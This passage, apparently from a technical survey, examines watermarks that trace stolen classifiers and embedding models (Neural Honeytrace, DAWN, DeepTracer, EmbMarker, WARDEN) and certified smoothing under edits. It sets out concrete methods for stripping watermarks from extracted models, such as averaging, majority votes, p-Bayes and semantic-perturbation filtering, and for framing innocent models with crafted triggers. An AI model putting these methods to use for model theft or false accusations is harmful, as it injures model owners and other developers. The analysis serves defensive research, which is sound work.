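3. It sometimes flips the answer to the watermark response at random, and does so more often for more similar queries. This lets the mark reach a thief who uses only the top label.
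4. The thief trains on these answers, and the surrogate learns that features of the trigger point towards the watermark response.
5. The judge later sends full triggers to the surrogate, where these features are strongest.

For image generators, Xu and colleagues write the mixing rule as

altered output = (1 − s^α) × ordinary output + s^α × watermark.

They set α to 2 for their classifiers. If the same rule applies to classifiers, a query with similarity 0.5 gets a quarter of its score from the watermark response, and one with similarity 0.1 gets only 1%. A second power, β, similarly controls the random flips. They set it to 3, so if the chance of a flip is s^β, where s is the similarity, it is 12.5% at similarity 0.5 and 0.1% at 0.1. Lower powers strengthen the watermark but reduce accuracy for customers.

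Averaging several answers reduces random variation but keeps any shift the answers share. If three crops of a picture resemble the trigger to the same degree, the answer for each contains about the same share of the watermark response, and so does the average of the three answers.

DAWN's false answers have no common direction. If a thief queries each of 100,000 pictures once, about 500 get a false label at full strength. If the thief averages the answers to three versions of each picture, about 1,500 get a false label at one-third strength. The total strength is the same, but a surrogate trained on these answers has to memorise each false label separately, and one-third strength is usually too little to change the top label. Honeytrace's small shifts all follow the same pattern, so a surrogate can learn them together.

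This reasoning also suggests that a majority vote on labels would be a better attack than averaging. If each version of a picture has a 12.5% chance of a flipped answer, and the flips are independent, a majority vote over three versions returns the flipped label only 4.3% of the time. The vote would also discard the mixed scores wherever mixing does not change the top label. None of the attacks in Xu and colleagues' main comparison takes a majority vote on labels across several versions of a picture.

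### Does information theory explain the result?

Xu and colleagues base their design on information theory, treating the API's answers as a channel that carries the watermark from the owner's model to the surrogate. Processing a message cannot add information about its source (the data-processing inequality), so a surrogate can carry no more information about the mark than the thief received in the answers.

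This gives the owner a good reason to put the mark into more answers. But the inequality sets only an upper limit on how much information about the mark gets through. Averaging is a form of processing, and it could destroy any amount of that information without violating the inequality. Experiments are needed to find out whether the mark survives.

Their own results show that spreading the mark over many answers is not enough. Xu and colleagues ran Honeytrace on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of trigger:

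| Honeytrace trigger | Hit rate, single answers | Hit rate, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Composite of ordinary features | 65.0% | 68.8% |
| White block of pixels | 57.2% | 19.1% |
| Recognisable object, such as a logo | 25.2% | 20.4% |

The mark was spread over many answers in all three cases, but the white-block trigger still lost two-thirds of its hits. Surrogate accuracy stayed at about 84%, so the only drawback for this thief was the extra queries. On CIFAR-100, averaging cut the white block's hit rate from 50.2% to 21.4% but raised the composite trigger's from 52.4% to 76.4%. The choice of trigger therefore matters at least as much as how the mark is embedded in the answers.

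Xu and colleagues also infer from their theory that a larger output space should carry a watermark better, but their results with classifiers don't support this. Averaged over ten extraction attacks, Honeytrace's hit rate fell from 58.6% with 10 classes to 55.6% with 100, 44.1% with 200 and 40.1% with 256. The networks and images also differed between these tasks, so the fall may have other causes.

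### Where Neural Honeytrace is weaker

Honeytrace's resistance to averaging varies between datasets. The hit rate rose on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but fell from 59.6% to 33.4% on Caltech-256 and from 52.8% to 34.2% on the bird dataset. Even the lower rates are high enough to prove copying with a few hundred queries.

Other attacks weakened the watermark more on CIFAR-10. A thief who ignored the scores and trained only on the top label cut the hit rate from 65.0% to 47.8%. In another attack, p-Bayes, the thief tries to undo the owner's changes. The thief simulates how a defence alters many possible answers and stores the results in a table. When an altered answer arrives from the API, the thief looks up all the original answers that could have produced it and averages them.

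With KnockoffNet queries, p-Bayes lowered Honeytrace's hit rate to 53.2% and raised the surrogate's accuracy from 83.2% to 85.8%. On Caltech-256, it lowered the hit rate from 59.6% to 22.2% and raised accuracy from 74.8% to 80.2%. p-Bayes helped the thief on both measures because it corrects the shared shift that averaging leaves in place.

The lowest CIFAR-10 hit rate in the main comparison was 36.6%, when the thief combined p-Bayes with synthetic queries. The thief made these queries by repeatedly altering 10,000 starting pictures to explore the decision boundaries of the owner's model. The resulting surrogate reached only 78.7% accuracy.

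An even better-informed thief came close to removing the mark. Xu and colleagues gave this thief examples of the model's true answers paired with the altered ones, which it used to train a network to convert one into the other. Honeytrace's hit rate fell to 11.8%, but the surrogate's accuracy also fell to 64.2%. The same attack cut the hit rates of EWE, the composite backdoor and MEA-Defender to between 4% and 11%, and their surrogates kept at least 85% accuracy.

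Honeytrace also makes a stolen model less accurate. On the bird pictures, surrogates trained on single answers reached 73% to 74% accuracy under the other four schemes but only 42.6% under Honeytrace. Averaging raised this to 50.0%. The owner's service lost much less accuracy, scoring 80.1% compared with about 82.5% under EWE, the composite backdoor and MEA-Defender.

This protection depends on the thief using unrelated pictures. When the thief queried the CIFAR-10 model with CIFAR-10 pictures, the surrogate reached 89.4% accuracy and the hit rate fell to 29.2%. Averaging still didn't help, leaving the hit rate at 31.6%. Training on top labels alone lowered the hit rate to 22.2% and barely reduced accuracy.

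Alongside their published code, Xu and colleagues report that in the worst case an owner needs 193,252 queries with MEA-Defender and 1,857 with Honeytrace. Both numbers follow from the printed formula, at hit rates of 2.0% and 20.4%. But the first comes from CIFAR-100 and the second from Caltech-256. The surrogate behind the MEA-Defender number also had only 46.5% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for a surrogate trained in the simplest way. Few thieves would accept that loss of accuracy, so the comparison makes MEA-Defender look weaker than it would be in practice.

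Xu and colleagues designed Honeytrace, chose its settings and ran all the rival schemes themselves. In their tests, DAWN's hit rate was below 50% even without averaging, while Szyller and colleagues had measured 71% to 100% on extracted surrogates. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues trained their surrogates for only 30 passes through the data. Szyller and colleagues found that false labels can slow training. One of their MNIST networks needed 100 passes to learn both the task and the mark, compared with 10 for the task alone.

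Results for EWE vary even more between research groups. Lukas and colleagues found that it survived ordinary retraining on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Shen and colleagues, who rebuilt EWE from its published description, found that its triggers barely distinguished extracted copies from independent models, with AUC scores from 49% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. If EWE's watermark hardly reaches the surrogate even without averaging, its low hit rate after averaging is weak evidence that averaging removed it.

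The evidence against DAWN is much firmer. Two groups found that averaging the answers to three versions of each query removes most of DAWN's watermark on CIFAR-10, as expected from its hash rule.

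## How much noise can a trigger tolerate before it fires on innocent inputs?

Szyller and colleagues designed a mapping function that gives similar pictures the same code before DAWN hashes them, so a near-copy of a marked picture should get the same false answer as the original. They did this to stop a thief from comparing or averaging DAWN's answers to near-copies of a picture.

A trigger's tolerance is the largest disturbance under which it still produces the watermark response. If the tolerance is high enough to cover the thief's near-copies of the trigger, pictures from honest customers may also produce that response.

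### How DAWN groups similar pictures

The mapping function replaces the picture with a short code in three steps:

1. The server runs the query through the owner's model and reads the activity of a middle layer, such as 100 numbers (features).
2. It sets each feature to 1 if it is above its median over a sample of training pictures, and to 0 otherwise. The example in the paper uses 5,000 pictures.
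3. It hashes the resulting 100 bits with the secret key, instead of hashing the picture.

Two pictures with the same code therefore get the same decision and the same shuffle of their class probabilities. The owner needs no extra network for this, and the thief cannot compute the code without the owner's model.

A single flipped bit produces an unrelated hash, so all 100 features have to stay on the same side of their medians. If each bit flips independently with probability 0.1%, the code stays the same with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. At 1% per bit, that probability falls to about 37%.

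The median makes zeros and ones equally common, but it may also put the threshold where pictures are densest. Suppose a feature's values follow a bell curve across pictures, and a random disturbance shifts the feature by s times the width of that curve. The bit then flips with probability arctan(s)/π. To keep this at 0.1%, s can be no larger than about 0.003. (In practice features often change together, so the flips concentrate on fewer pictures and more codes survive than this calculation suggests.)

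### Why some small changes must alter the code

No mapping function can protect every picture against every small change, unless it gives all pictures the same code. To see why, suppose that the code M never changes when a picture moves by less than some distance ε. Take any two pictures, a and b, and gradually blend one into the other in steps shorter than ε. No step changes the code, so

M(a) = M(x₁) = M(x₂) = … = M(b),

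where x₁, x₂ and so on are the blends. Every picture then has the same code and the same hash, and DAWN must mark all queries or none.

The argument holds for any connected input space, meaning one without gaps. Stored images have gaps because brightness comes in 256 levels, but a similar argument works if we change one pixel by one level at a time. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so we can turn any image into any other in at most 784 × 255 = 199,920 steps. If no step changes the code, all the images have the same code.

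A useful mapping function therefore divides the input space into cells. The owner can hope that few real pictures lie near a border between cells, but the thief can search for borders by blending pictures. At a marking rate of 0.5%, most borders separate two unmarked cells, so crossing one has no visible effect. At the edge of a marked cell, the answer may change from "frog" to "truck" between two nearly identical pictures.

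Such a jump does not prove that the API falsified an answer, because an ordinary classifier's label also changes abruptly at its decision boundaries. An owner could hide the marks completely by using the model's predicted label as the code, so that cell borders and decision boundaries coincide. But to mark a cell, the owner would then have to give wrong answers for an entire class.

### The test on handwritten digits

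Szyller and colleagues tested the mapping function on 10,000 MNIST digits, of which DAWN had marked 121. They sent ten disturbed copies of each digit and checked whether the code and the model's own label stayed the same. The table gives the results for the second strongest of five disturbances.

| Result for a disturbed copy | Copies of all digits | Copies of marked digits |
|---|---|---|
| Same label, same code | 99.63% | 85.12% |
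| Same label, different code | 0.24% | 7.52% |
| Different label | 0.13% | 7.36% |

They conclude that 85% of the watermark would stay in the thief's training set. But the percentages for marked digits fit 1,030, 91 and 89 out of 1,210, which is ten copies of each of the 121 digits. The percentages are therefore shares of queries rather than of digits, and a thief who compares all ten copies of a digit has ten chances to notice a disagreement.

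If each noisy copy has an independent 7.52% chance of changing the code, ten copies of each digit would expose 1 − 0.9248¹⁰, or about 54%, of the marked digits. A thief who also discards digits when the model's own label changes would remove about 80%. The true figures depend on how the changes are distributed across digits. The 91 code changes could all come from ten digits near cell borders, which would expose 8% of the marked digits, or from 91 different digits, which would expose 75%.

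A majority vote works much less well for the thief. If the changes are independent, only about one marked digit in 2,000 would have five or more of its ten copies get a new code, so the wrong label would nearly always win. Unlike with a plain hash, the thief would do better to discard every picture that gets inconsistent answers.

Szyller and colleagues mainly argue that the code changes about as often as the model's own label, so the thief cannot tell a marked picture from an ordinary one near a decision boundary. The two rates are similar within each column, but the marked digits were far less stable than the rest. They made up 1.2% of the digits but accounted for about 38% of the code changes and 68% of the label changes.

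The paper does not explain this gap. A keyed hash picks the marked digits as if at random, so they should be no more fragile than others. If the lower rate for all digits also applies to marked ones, code changes would expose only about 2% of the marked digits, and the conclusion holds. It fails if the higher rate is right, because about 180 of the roughly 220 visible disagreements would then come from marked digits, and the thief could discard every digit with a disagreement and lose at most about 2% of the data.

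The paper's other experiments used the plain hash, so they do not show how the mapping function affects the surrogate's hit rate or how it performs on photographs, which vary more than digits.

The mapping function might even make the averaging attack help the owner. If several crops of a truck photograph all get the label "frog", the thief trains the surrogate on a small region of false labels instead of one isolated exception. The surrogate's trigger might then tolerate more noise at serving time. Nobody seems to have tested this for DAWN.

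### Larger regions and clustered errors

How tolerance affects innocent customers depends on whether the owner has a fixed list of triggers or lets a hash choose cells.

Suppose a model has a fixed list of triggers and gives the watermark response to every input within distance r of one. If innocent inputs are spread evenly through a space with d dimensions, the number that get this response grows as r^d. In ten dimensions, doubling r multiplies that number by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If one innocent input in a million got the watermark response at the original distance, about one in a thousand would get it at double the distance.

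Photographs make up only a small part of the possible pixel combinations, so the relevant dimension is the number of ways in which photographs near the trigger vary. The trigger's location also affects how much noise it can tolerate. An abstract picture may have no photographs nearby, in which case its region can grow a good deal before it includes any, but a mislabelled truck photograph has other truck photographs around it from the start.

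The volume calculation assumes the owner wants the trigger to withstand a thief who adds noise in the worst direction. Tolerance to random noise alone is easier to achieve, because random noise rarely points towards a neighbouring picture.

With hashed cells, the average error rate does not depend on cell size. If DAWN marks 0.5% of cells at random, each query has a 0.5% chance of landing in a marked cell, whether that cell holds one picture or a thousand. But larger cells concentrate the errors on fewer customers.

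Suppose a customer sends 1,000 different pictures. Under a plain hash, they get about five wrong answers, and almost every such customer gets at least one. If the pictures instead fall evenly into ten cells, about 4.9% of customers (1 − 0.995¹⁰) have at least one marked cell and get at least 100 wrong answers, and the rest get none. A factory camera that photographs the same part all day might send every picture to a single cell, in which case one such customer in 200 would get only wrong answers.

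Large cells also make the watermark less reliable for the owner. If a thief's 100,000 pictures fall into only 100 cells, there is a 61% chance that none of these cells is marked, in which case the surrogate carries no watermark. If some are marked, the triggers within each cell resemble one another, so an unrelated model that matches one will often match many. The binomial formula treats these matches as independent, so it would overstate the evidence.

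DAWN's actual 100-bit code allows about 10³⁰ combinations, so clustering may be rare. Correlated features would reduce the number of combinations in use, but Szyller and colleagues do not report how many different pictures share a code. That count would show how unevenly the errors fall on customers.

### Triggers that unrelated models already answer

False triggering affects the owner's customers, who get a watermark response from the marked model when they send an innocent input. A false claim affects another developer when the judge wrongly calls their unrelated model a copy because it passed the owner's test. Making a trigger more conspicuous can increase either risk. Researchers measure false triggering by sending innocent inputs to a marked model, and the risk of false claims by sending triggers to unmarked models.

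In *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking*, Guo and Potkonjak (2019) studied how patterns that the owner adds to ordinary pictures can lead to false claims of ownership. A prominent pattern can hide part of the object and cause an unmarked model to give the planted label by mistake. A faint pattern avoids this, but a thief may be able to remove the watermark by training the model a little further.

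They looked for better places to put the pattern with differential evolution, a search method that repeatedly combines and compares candidate solutions. Each new candidate is

P = P₀ + F × (P₁ − P₂),

where P₀, P₁ and P₂ are existing candidates and F sets the size of the change. The search kept a new candidate if an unmarked network recognised the original objects more often with that pattern on top. For CIFAR-10, one pattern was a "key" of 64 scattered pixels, each brightened or darkened by 100 out of 255 steps. Another was a logo, for which the search also chose the position and transparency.

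Compared with random pixel positions, the search cut the rate at which unmarked models gave the planted label to as little as a tenth for the key and about half for the logo. An unmarked ResNet-18 gave the planted label to 1.08% of pictures with the key, while a marked one gave it to 93.67%. The unmarked network was 94.13% accurate on clean pictures. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each would get 0.65% of the pictures, so there was little room to lower the 1.08% rate further.

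If the judge requires at least 15 matches out of 20 and matches are independent, the chance of an accidental pass varies roughly with the fifteenth power of the match rate. Halving the match rate therefore makes an accidental pass about 2¹⁵, or 33,000, times less likely.

The evolved key also withstood further training, which lowered its hit rate by only 0.29 percentage points, compared with 73.97 for an earlier key made of changes too small to see. A well-placed pattern can therefore be strong without often misleading unmarked models.

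However, Guo and Potkonjak did not test altered queries, and in their threat model nothing changes a query before it reaches the suspect model. A change of 100 brightness steps is about four times typical noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the key would probably survive moderate noise. But the search moved the key's pixels towards the edges of the picture, where they do not cover the object. A thief could blank out the border, which would probably remove much of the key and do little harm to pictures of centred objects.

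### DeepTracer's estimate of false triggering

*DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds triggers from ordinary pictures so that a thief who copies the main task also copies the watermark. The owner picks four classes that together cover the range of the model's features, shrinks one picture from each to a quarter of its size, and joins them into a single composite. The owner then labels these composites with the class to which an unmarked model assigns the lowest probability. On CIFAR-10, a composite of an airplane, a cat, a horse and a truck gets the label "frog".

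The owner then keeps only the triggers that receive the planted label from both the marked model and a trial surrogate, but not from an unmarked model. From these, the owner selects the 2,000 that the trial surrogate labels "frog" most confidently.

The composites tolerate a lot of distortion. In tests on watermarked models, the lowest hit rate was 64% under Gaussian noise, 71% under blurring and nearly 100% when the inputs had fewer brightness levels. Cropping pushed the hit rate below the 20% pass mark only at strengths that badly damaged ordinary accuracy.

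Yang and colleagues also tested a thief who adds noise to every query sent to the owner's API. The surrogates kept hit rates of at least 36%, but their accuracy was only 28% to 47%. Accuracy was just as poor at a noise level of 0.001, which is invisible, whereas a surrogate trained on the same kind of pictures without noise reached 80%. Something other than the noise probably lowered the accuracy, so the experiment is weak evidence that adding noise to queries makes a surrogate less accurate.

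To show that the watermark is hard to trigger by mistake, they assume that an arbitrary input gets the planted label with probability 1/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, 2,000 inputs and a pass mark of 20%, the chance of passing is about 10⁻⁴⁰ by the binomial formula. They use the same formula for the risk that an unmarked model passes the test with the owner's triggers and the risk that someone else's inputs pass the test on the marked model. They call the second risk false triggering.

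This differs from the risk to customers, because a single wrong answer harms a customer even if a set of 2,000 inputs would never reach the pass mark. The assumed rate of 1/K does not measure that harm either, because even a perfect model answers "frog" 10% of the time in a balanced ten-class task, where 10% of the pictures show frogs.

The formula also holds only if the inputs are independent. If someone sends the marked model 2,000 pictures of frogs, it will label most of them "frog", so the chance of passing is close to one. A judge can reject these pictures because their labels are correct, but the formula doesn't account for this. Nearly identical pictures cause a similar problem, because the model tends to give them all the same label.

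Measurements on unmarked CIFAR-10 models show when the 1/K assumption works. The expected hit rate is 10%.

| Trigger | Hit rate on an unmarked model |
|---|---|
| DeepTracer composites | 0.00% |
| EWE | 0.91% |
| MEA-Defender | 2.01% |
| Text stamped on the picture | 6.39% |
| Abstract pictures (Adi's scheme) | 9.66% |
| Ordinary pictures with random labels, moved away from decision boundaries | 10.24% |
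| Unrelated pictures, all with one planted label | 18.56% |

The assumption fits the two schemes with varied or random labels. It fails for unrelated pictures that all share one label, because the model may happen to assign that label often to unfamiliar inputs. If an owner used such triggers with DeepTracer's rules, an unmarked model with a true match rate of 18.56% would match at least 20% of 2,000 new triggers about 5% of the time, instead of once in 10⁴⁰.

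DeepTracer's own rate of zero is partly due to the filter, which removes every trigger that an unmarked model answers in the planted way. Tests on other models are more informative. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model matched 0.06% of the triggers, and a model trained on pictures with patches pasted in from other pictures matched 4.50%. Models carrying other composite watermarks matched between 3.29% and 7.64%. These rates are all well below 20%, so an honest owner is unlikely to accuse an unrelated model by mistake.

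These tests don't measure how often innocent inputs trigger the watermark, because they used unmarked models or models with other marks. On ordinary test pictures, the marked CIFAR-10 model was about as accurate as an unmarked one (85.59% vs. 85.31%), so the watermark rarely affects normal queries. The innocent inputs most at risk are collages, such as a page of thumbnails that includes an airplane, a cat, a horse and a truck. A direct test would send the marked model collages of many different classes and count how often it answers "frog".

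### When the owner is dishonest

The match rates above apply to triggers that the owner made honestly. Liu and colleagues studied an accuser who makes triggers to incriminate models that others trained.

The accuser trains a model and several independent models for the same task. They then alter ordinary pictures in small steps until all of these models tend to give the same wrong label. No pixel value may change by more than 16 out of 255. Models the accuser has never seen often make the same mistakes.

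The table gives results for suspect models that differed from the accuser's in both design and training data. The pass marks are averages of scores from independent and stolen models.

| Suspect model | Adi's scheme: hit rate | Pass mark | DAWN: hit rate | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 29.0% | 69.3% | 38.5% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 72.6% | 23.5% | 87.6% | 42.5% |
| Amazon's Rekognition face-analysis service | 68.4% | 42.4% | 68.0% | 26.0% |

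All six false claims succeeded. The claim against the CIFAR-10 model under DAWN would have failed under the strictest pass mark, which was 76% and was taken from stolen models only.

The attack takes little compute. For CIFAR-10, the accuser trained ten independent models in 18 minutes each and made the triggers in about 14 minutes, for a total of just over three hours on one graphics processor. The accuser's own model could also be mediocre, since one with 75.0% accuracy was enough to make false claims against a CIFAR-10 model with 86.3% accuracy.

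DAWN's mapping function makes one step of this attack easier. The judge checks that the wrong label is the one the secret key prescribes for the picture's code, so an accuser who alters the picture has to keep its code unchanged. More than 88% of the altered pictures kept their code, and the accuser can discard the rest. The tolerance that protects DAWN against a thief's near-copies therefore also helps a dishonest owner tamper with the trigger.

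A plain hash would not prevent the attack, though. The accuser could craft a picture that other models classify as "frog", then change single pixels until the hash also gives "frog". With ten classes, this should take about ten attempts. If the judge also checks that the hash falls in the 0.5% marked for false answers, it should take about 2,000 attempts, which is still trivial for a computer.

The risk of false claims limits how far a judge can lower the pass mark to catch thieves who add noise. DAWN's CIFAR-10 ResNet had a hit rate of about 40% at noise 0.5, and a pass mark low enough to catch it would also flag the independent CIFAR-10 model, which matched 69.3% of the crafted triggers. A judge therefore cannot use the hit rate alone to tell a disguised copy from a falsely accused independent model.

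An innocent developer can defend against crafted triggers by training on deliberately altered pictures. In one test on CIFAR-10, this lowered the hit rate from 94.3% to 32.5% but also cut ordinary accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. The reduced hit rate was still above the 29.0% pass mark for Adi's scheme.

Liu and colleagues think it would be more effective for the judge to train several independent models and run the accuser's triggers on them. If those models also pass the test, the judge should reject the claim. The judge would have to limit the number of disputes or charge for them, because an accuser with unlimited attempts could learn how the judge's models behave and craft triggers on which they fail the test.

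For some watermarks, the judge could instead choose the triggers before the owner trains the model. This does not work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries. DAWN's design includes no proof that a customer sent a particular picture, so a dishonest owner can invent the query.

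## Why does smoothing fail against edits that keep the meaning?

Smoothing and DAWN's mapping function both tolerate small changes to an input, which for images has so far meant small changes in pixel values. But shifting or rotating an image, or paraphrasing a text, can change many pixels or characters and leave the correct answer the same. These edits can move an input much further than smoothing with pixel noise can certify.

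### Distance in pixels and distance in meaning

Suppose a handwritten "1" is a white stroke on black, 20 pixels high and 2 pixels wide. Moving it sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels from white to black and 20 from black to white. With black as 0 and white as 1, the straight-line distance between the two images is √40, or about 6.3. That is about ten times the certified radius of 0.64 in the earlier example, although the digit looks the same.

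Adding more noise does not help, because the noise needed would hide the digit. Even when all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the certified radius is 3.2σ, so a radius of 6.3 needs a σ of about 2, which is twice the range from black to white. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, says smoothing's guarantees cover additive perturbations, meaning changes that add something to the input values.

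The label may stay the same even without a guarantee. A classifier trained on digits in many positions will probably label both versions "1", but the noise doesn't contribute to this. At σ = 0.5, the noisy copies of the two pictures are centred more than twelve standard deviations apart, so the two votes are taken over different inputs.

Text has the same mismatch. "The fee is now due" and "The fee is not due" differ by one character and have opposite meanings. "Payment is required immediately" means much the same as the first sentence but shares only one word with it.

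In DAWN, a mapping function that gives a picture the same code despite pixel noise may still give a rotated copy a new one. If a rotation flips each of the code's 100 bits independently with a probability of 5%, the code stays the same only 0.6% of the time. A thief could then take a majority vote over the model's answers to a few rotated copies, as with a plain hash.

The mismatch also works against a thief who adds pixel noise to queries. Noise can hide a trigger made of particular pixel values, but a trigger can also be an object, an arrangement of objects or a drawing style. DeepTracer's composites usually still worked under Gaussian noise. Noise strong enough to hide a trigger object would also hide other objects of similar size and contrast, and customers may want the model to recognise those.

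### Smoothing over the edit itself

For pictures, one solution is to randomise the edit instead of the pixels. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) points out that many edits that greatly change a picture's pixels have only a few parameters. A rotation has one, the angle, and a shift has two.

Their method is called transformation-specific smoothing. Write φ(x, α) for the picture x after an edit with parameter α. The server draws random parameters ε, applies the edit with each of them, and returns

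g(x) = the label y with the largest P(f(φ(x, ε)) = y).

The mathematics is simplest for edits that add up. Brightening a picture by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening it by 0.3, as long as no pixel reaches the limit of the scale. If ε follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the earlier formula for the certified radius still holds, but the radius is now in units of the edit. With σ = 0.3 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is about 0.38, so the label cannot change if the whole picture becomes lighter or darker by up to 38% of the brightness range. A change of that size moves a CIFAR-10 picture by about 21 in pixel distance, while pixel noise with the same σ and vote shares would certify a distance of only 0.38. The brightness edit certifies a distance 55 times larger, the square root of the number of pixel values, because all of its random variation goes in one direction.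 For shifts, a σ of 5 pixels and the same vote shares certify any move of up to 6.4 pixels, which covers the one-pixel move of the stroke.

Rotations don't add up exactly. Software has to blend neighbouring pixels after each one, so two rotations of 15° give slightly different pixel values from a single rotation of 30°. Li and colleagues solve this by combining many ordinary certificates:

1. They choose closely spaced angles across the range, for example 556 of them for a CIFAR-10 picture.
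2. They rotate the picture to each angle, add pixel noise, take a vote and calculate the certified radius.
3. They calculate an upper limit on how far the picture at any other angle can be, in pixel distance, from the picture at the nearest chosen angle.
4. If the label is the same at every chosen angle and the smallest radius exceeds this limit, no rotation in the range can change the label.

The pixel noise therefore only has to cover the gaps between neighbouring angles.

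Other edits, such as defocus blur, have no convenient formula. In *GSmooth*, Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to imitate them. The network encodes the picture and the edit's parameter separately and adds the two codes, which makes its behaviour easier to analyse. The researchers added noise to both the parameter and the combined code, calculated a radius for the imitation, and reduced it to allow for the imitation's errors.

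The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share of test pictures that the model is guaranteed to label correctly under the whole range of edits. An ordinary model labels 88.6% of the unedited pictures correctly.

| Edit | TSS | GSmooth |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of up to 20 pixels | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 40% | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 63.6% | 67.4% |
| Rotation of up to 10° | 70.6% | 65.6% |
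| Change of size, up to 30% | 58.8% | 54.3% |
| Pixelation | none | 45.3% |
| Zoom blur | none | 44.6% |
| Defocus blur | none | 25.0% |

Larger images are harder to certify. For rotations of up to 30°, Li and colleagues certified 63.6% of test images on CIFAR-10 but 30.4% on ImageNet. In *General Lipschitz* (2023), Korzh, Pautov and colleagues later improved some of the ImageNet results by calculating how fast the smoothed score can change as the edit's parameters change. For shifts of up to 56 pixels along each axis, they certified 49%, compared with 28% for TSS, Li and colleagues' method.

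Each certificate covers only the edits its designers chose, and combining edits lowers certified accuracy. When Li and colleagues allowed blur, shift, brightness and contrast together on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 58.2%, even though they limited shifts to 5 pixels and changes in brightness and contrast to 10%.

Newer work uses richer edits. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) replaces noise with computer-generated new views of a radar image. With the same number of classifier runs, this method withstood attacks better than Gaussian noise and improved accuracy on unattacked images, but it required more computation. These experiments measured robustness to particular attacks, which is weaker than a certificate. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) aims for formal guarantees.

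These methods were all designed for ordinary classifiers, but the rule for voting applies to triggers too. A vote over random rotations would break a trigger that depends on exact pixel positions, but not one that the model recognises at any angle. The thief would also need a model that classifies rotated pictures accurately. In Li and colleagues' tests, an attacker who tried random rotations of up to 10° cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 model from 88.6% to 65.6%. A vote would probably recover some of the lost accuracy.

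### Why a paraphrase is not like a rotation

A paraphrase has nothing equivalent to an angle. If ten words in a sentence each have three acceptable forms, the sentence has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions, even without reordering its clauses. No short list of numbers can describe these versions so that a small change in the numbers always gives a similar sentence. A series of acceptable rewordings can also gradually change the meaning.

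A server can still have a language model paraphrase each query at random and then take a vote, but it is hard to prove anything about the result. The certificate for brightness relies on the overlap between random copies of the original picture and random copies of the edited one, which is known exactly because both follow bell curves. A similar certificate for text would require knowing the overlap between the paraphrases of a sentence and the paraphrases of its reworded version.

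Let δ be the share of probability that does not overlap between the paraphrases of the original sentence and those of the reworded one. Rewording the sentence can then change any label's share of the vote by at most δ, so a label that leads by more than 2δ still wins. With δ = 0.1, a lead of more than 20 percentage points is enough. But the paraphraser may write quite different sentences for the two versions, in which case δ is close to 1 and the rule guarantees nothing. A certificate would also need a limit on δ that holds for every acceptable rewording, and nobody can list them all.

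### Finding marked texts in an embedding service

Simple changes to the text work well against some watermarks, and a thief can make them without a certificate. The best evidence comes from services that turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Customers use embeddings for search and classification. A thief can collect them and train a surrogate to produce similar ones.

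EmbMarker, a scheme from 2023, uses moderately common words as triggers. When a text contains one, the service returns

e′ = Norm((1 − λ) × e + λ × t),

where e is the true embedding, t is a secret vector, λ is the strength of the mark, and Norm rescales the result to length one. A surrogate trained on these embeddings learns to move texts with trigger words towards t. The judge checks whether the suspect model places such texts closer to t than other texts. A later scheme, WARDEN, uses several secret vectors.

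The thief can remove trigger words by paraphrasing. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack in which the thief requests embeddings for several paraphrases of each text and combines them. Paraphrases without the trigger word dilute the watermark. The method is the same as the averaging attack, except that the thief rewords the text instead of adding noise.

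Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this attack in *RegionMarker* on SST-2, a set of short texts labelled by sentiment, using five paraphrases of each text from the language model GPT-4o mini. Before the attack, embeddings of texts with WARDEN's triggers were closer to the secret vector than those of other texts by 0.044 in cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The attack reduced this difference to 0.0001, while the accuracy of a classifier built on the stolen embeddings fell only from 93.3% to 92.0%.

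Paraphrasing works less well on longer texts. *Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile* (Fei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reports that on news articles from the AG News dataset, the evidence against the thief was at least as strong after paraphrasing as before. Most paraphrases of a long text probably keep at least one trigger word.

Fei and colleagues' own method, the semantic perturbation attack, does the opposite of paraphrasing. It keeps the trigger words and changes the meaning around them:

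1. For each text, the thief uses a small local model to pick ten passages from a general collection that differ from it most in meaning.
2. The thief adds each passage to the end of the text and sends the ten longer versions to the service along with the original.
3. The thief measures how tightly the returned embeddings cluster.
4. The thief discards texts whose embeddings cluster unusually tightly and trains the surrogate on the rest.

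The attack works because the secret vector does not depend on the meaning. An unrelated passage moves the embedding of an unmarked text a long way, but a marked text keeps the same share of t in every version. Suppose that t is perpendicular to two true embeddings whose cosine similarity is c. After marking, their similarity is

c′ = ((1 − λ)² × c + λ²) / ((1 − λ)² + λ²).

This is a weighted average of c and 1, so the marked embeddings are always closer together than the true ones. With λ = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the similarity rises to 0.58. The difference is easier to detect with ten versions of each text. The detectors described earlier use the same clue when they look for labels that stay too stable under noise.

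Fei and colleagues tested the attack on 5,000 texts from each of four datasets:

| Texts | Watermark | Marked texts discarded | Unmarked texts discarded | Classifier accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron e-mails | EmbMarker | 91.5% | 1.3% | 92.0% → 91.4% |
| Enron e-mails | WARDEN | 92.9% | 2.1% | 92.2% → 92.4% |
| SST-2 | EmbMarker | 95.7% | 2.3% | 91.6% → 91.0% |
| SST-2 | WARDEN | 95.7% | 2.3% | 91.0% → 90.0% |
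| MIND news | EmbMarker | 100% | 0% | 70.2% → 70.0% |
| MIND news | WARDEN | 84.2% | 1.2% | 71.8% → 70.0% |
| AG News | EmbMarker | 97.7% | 19.6% | 88.8% → 89.8% |
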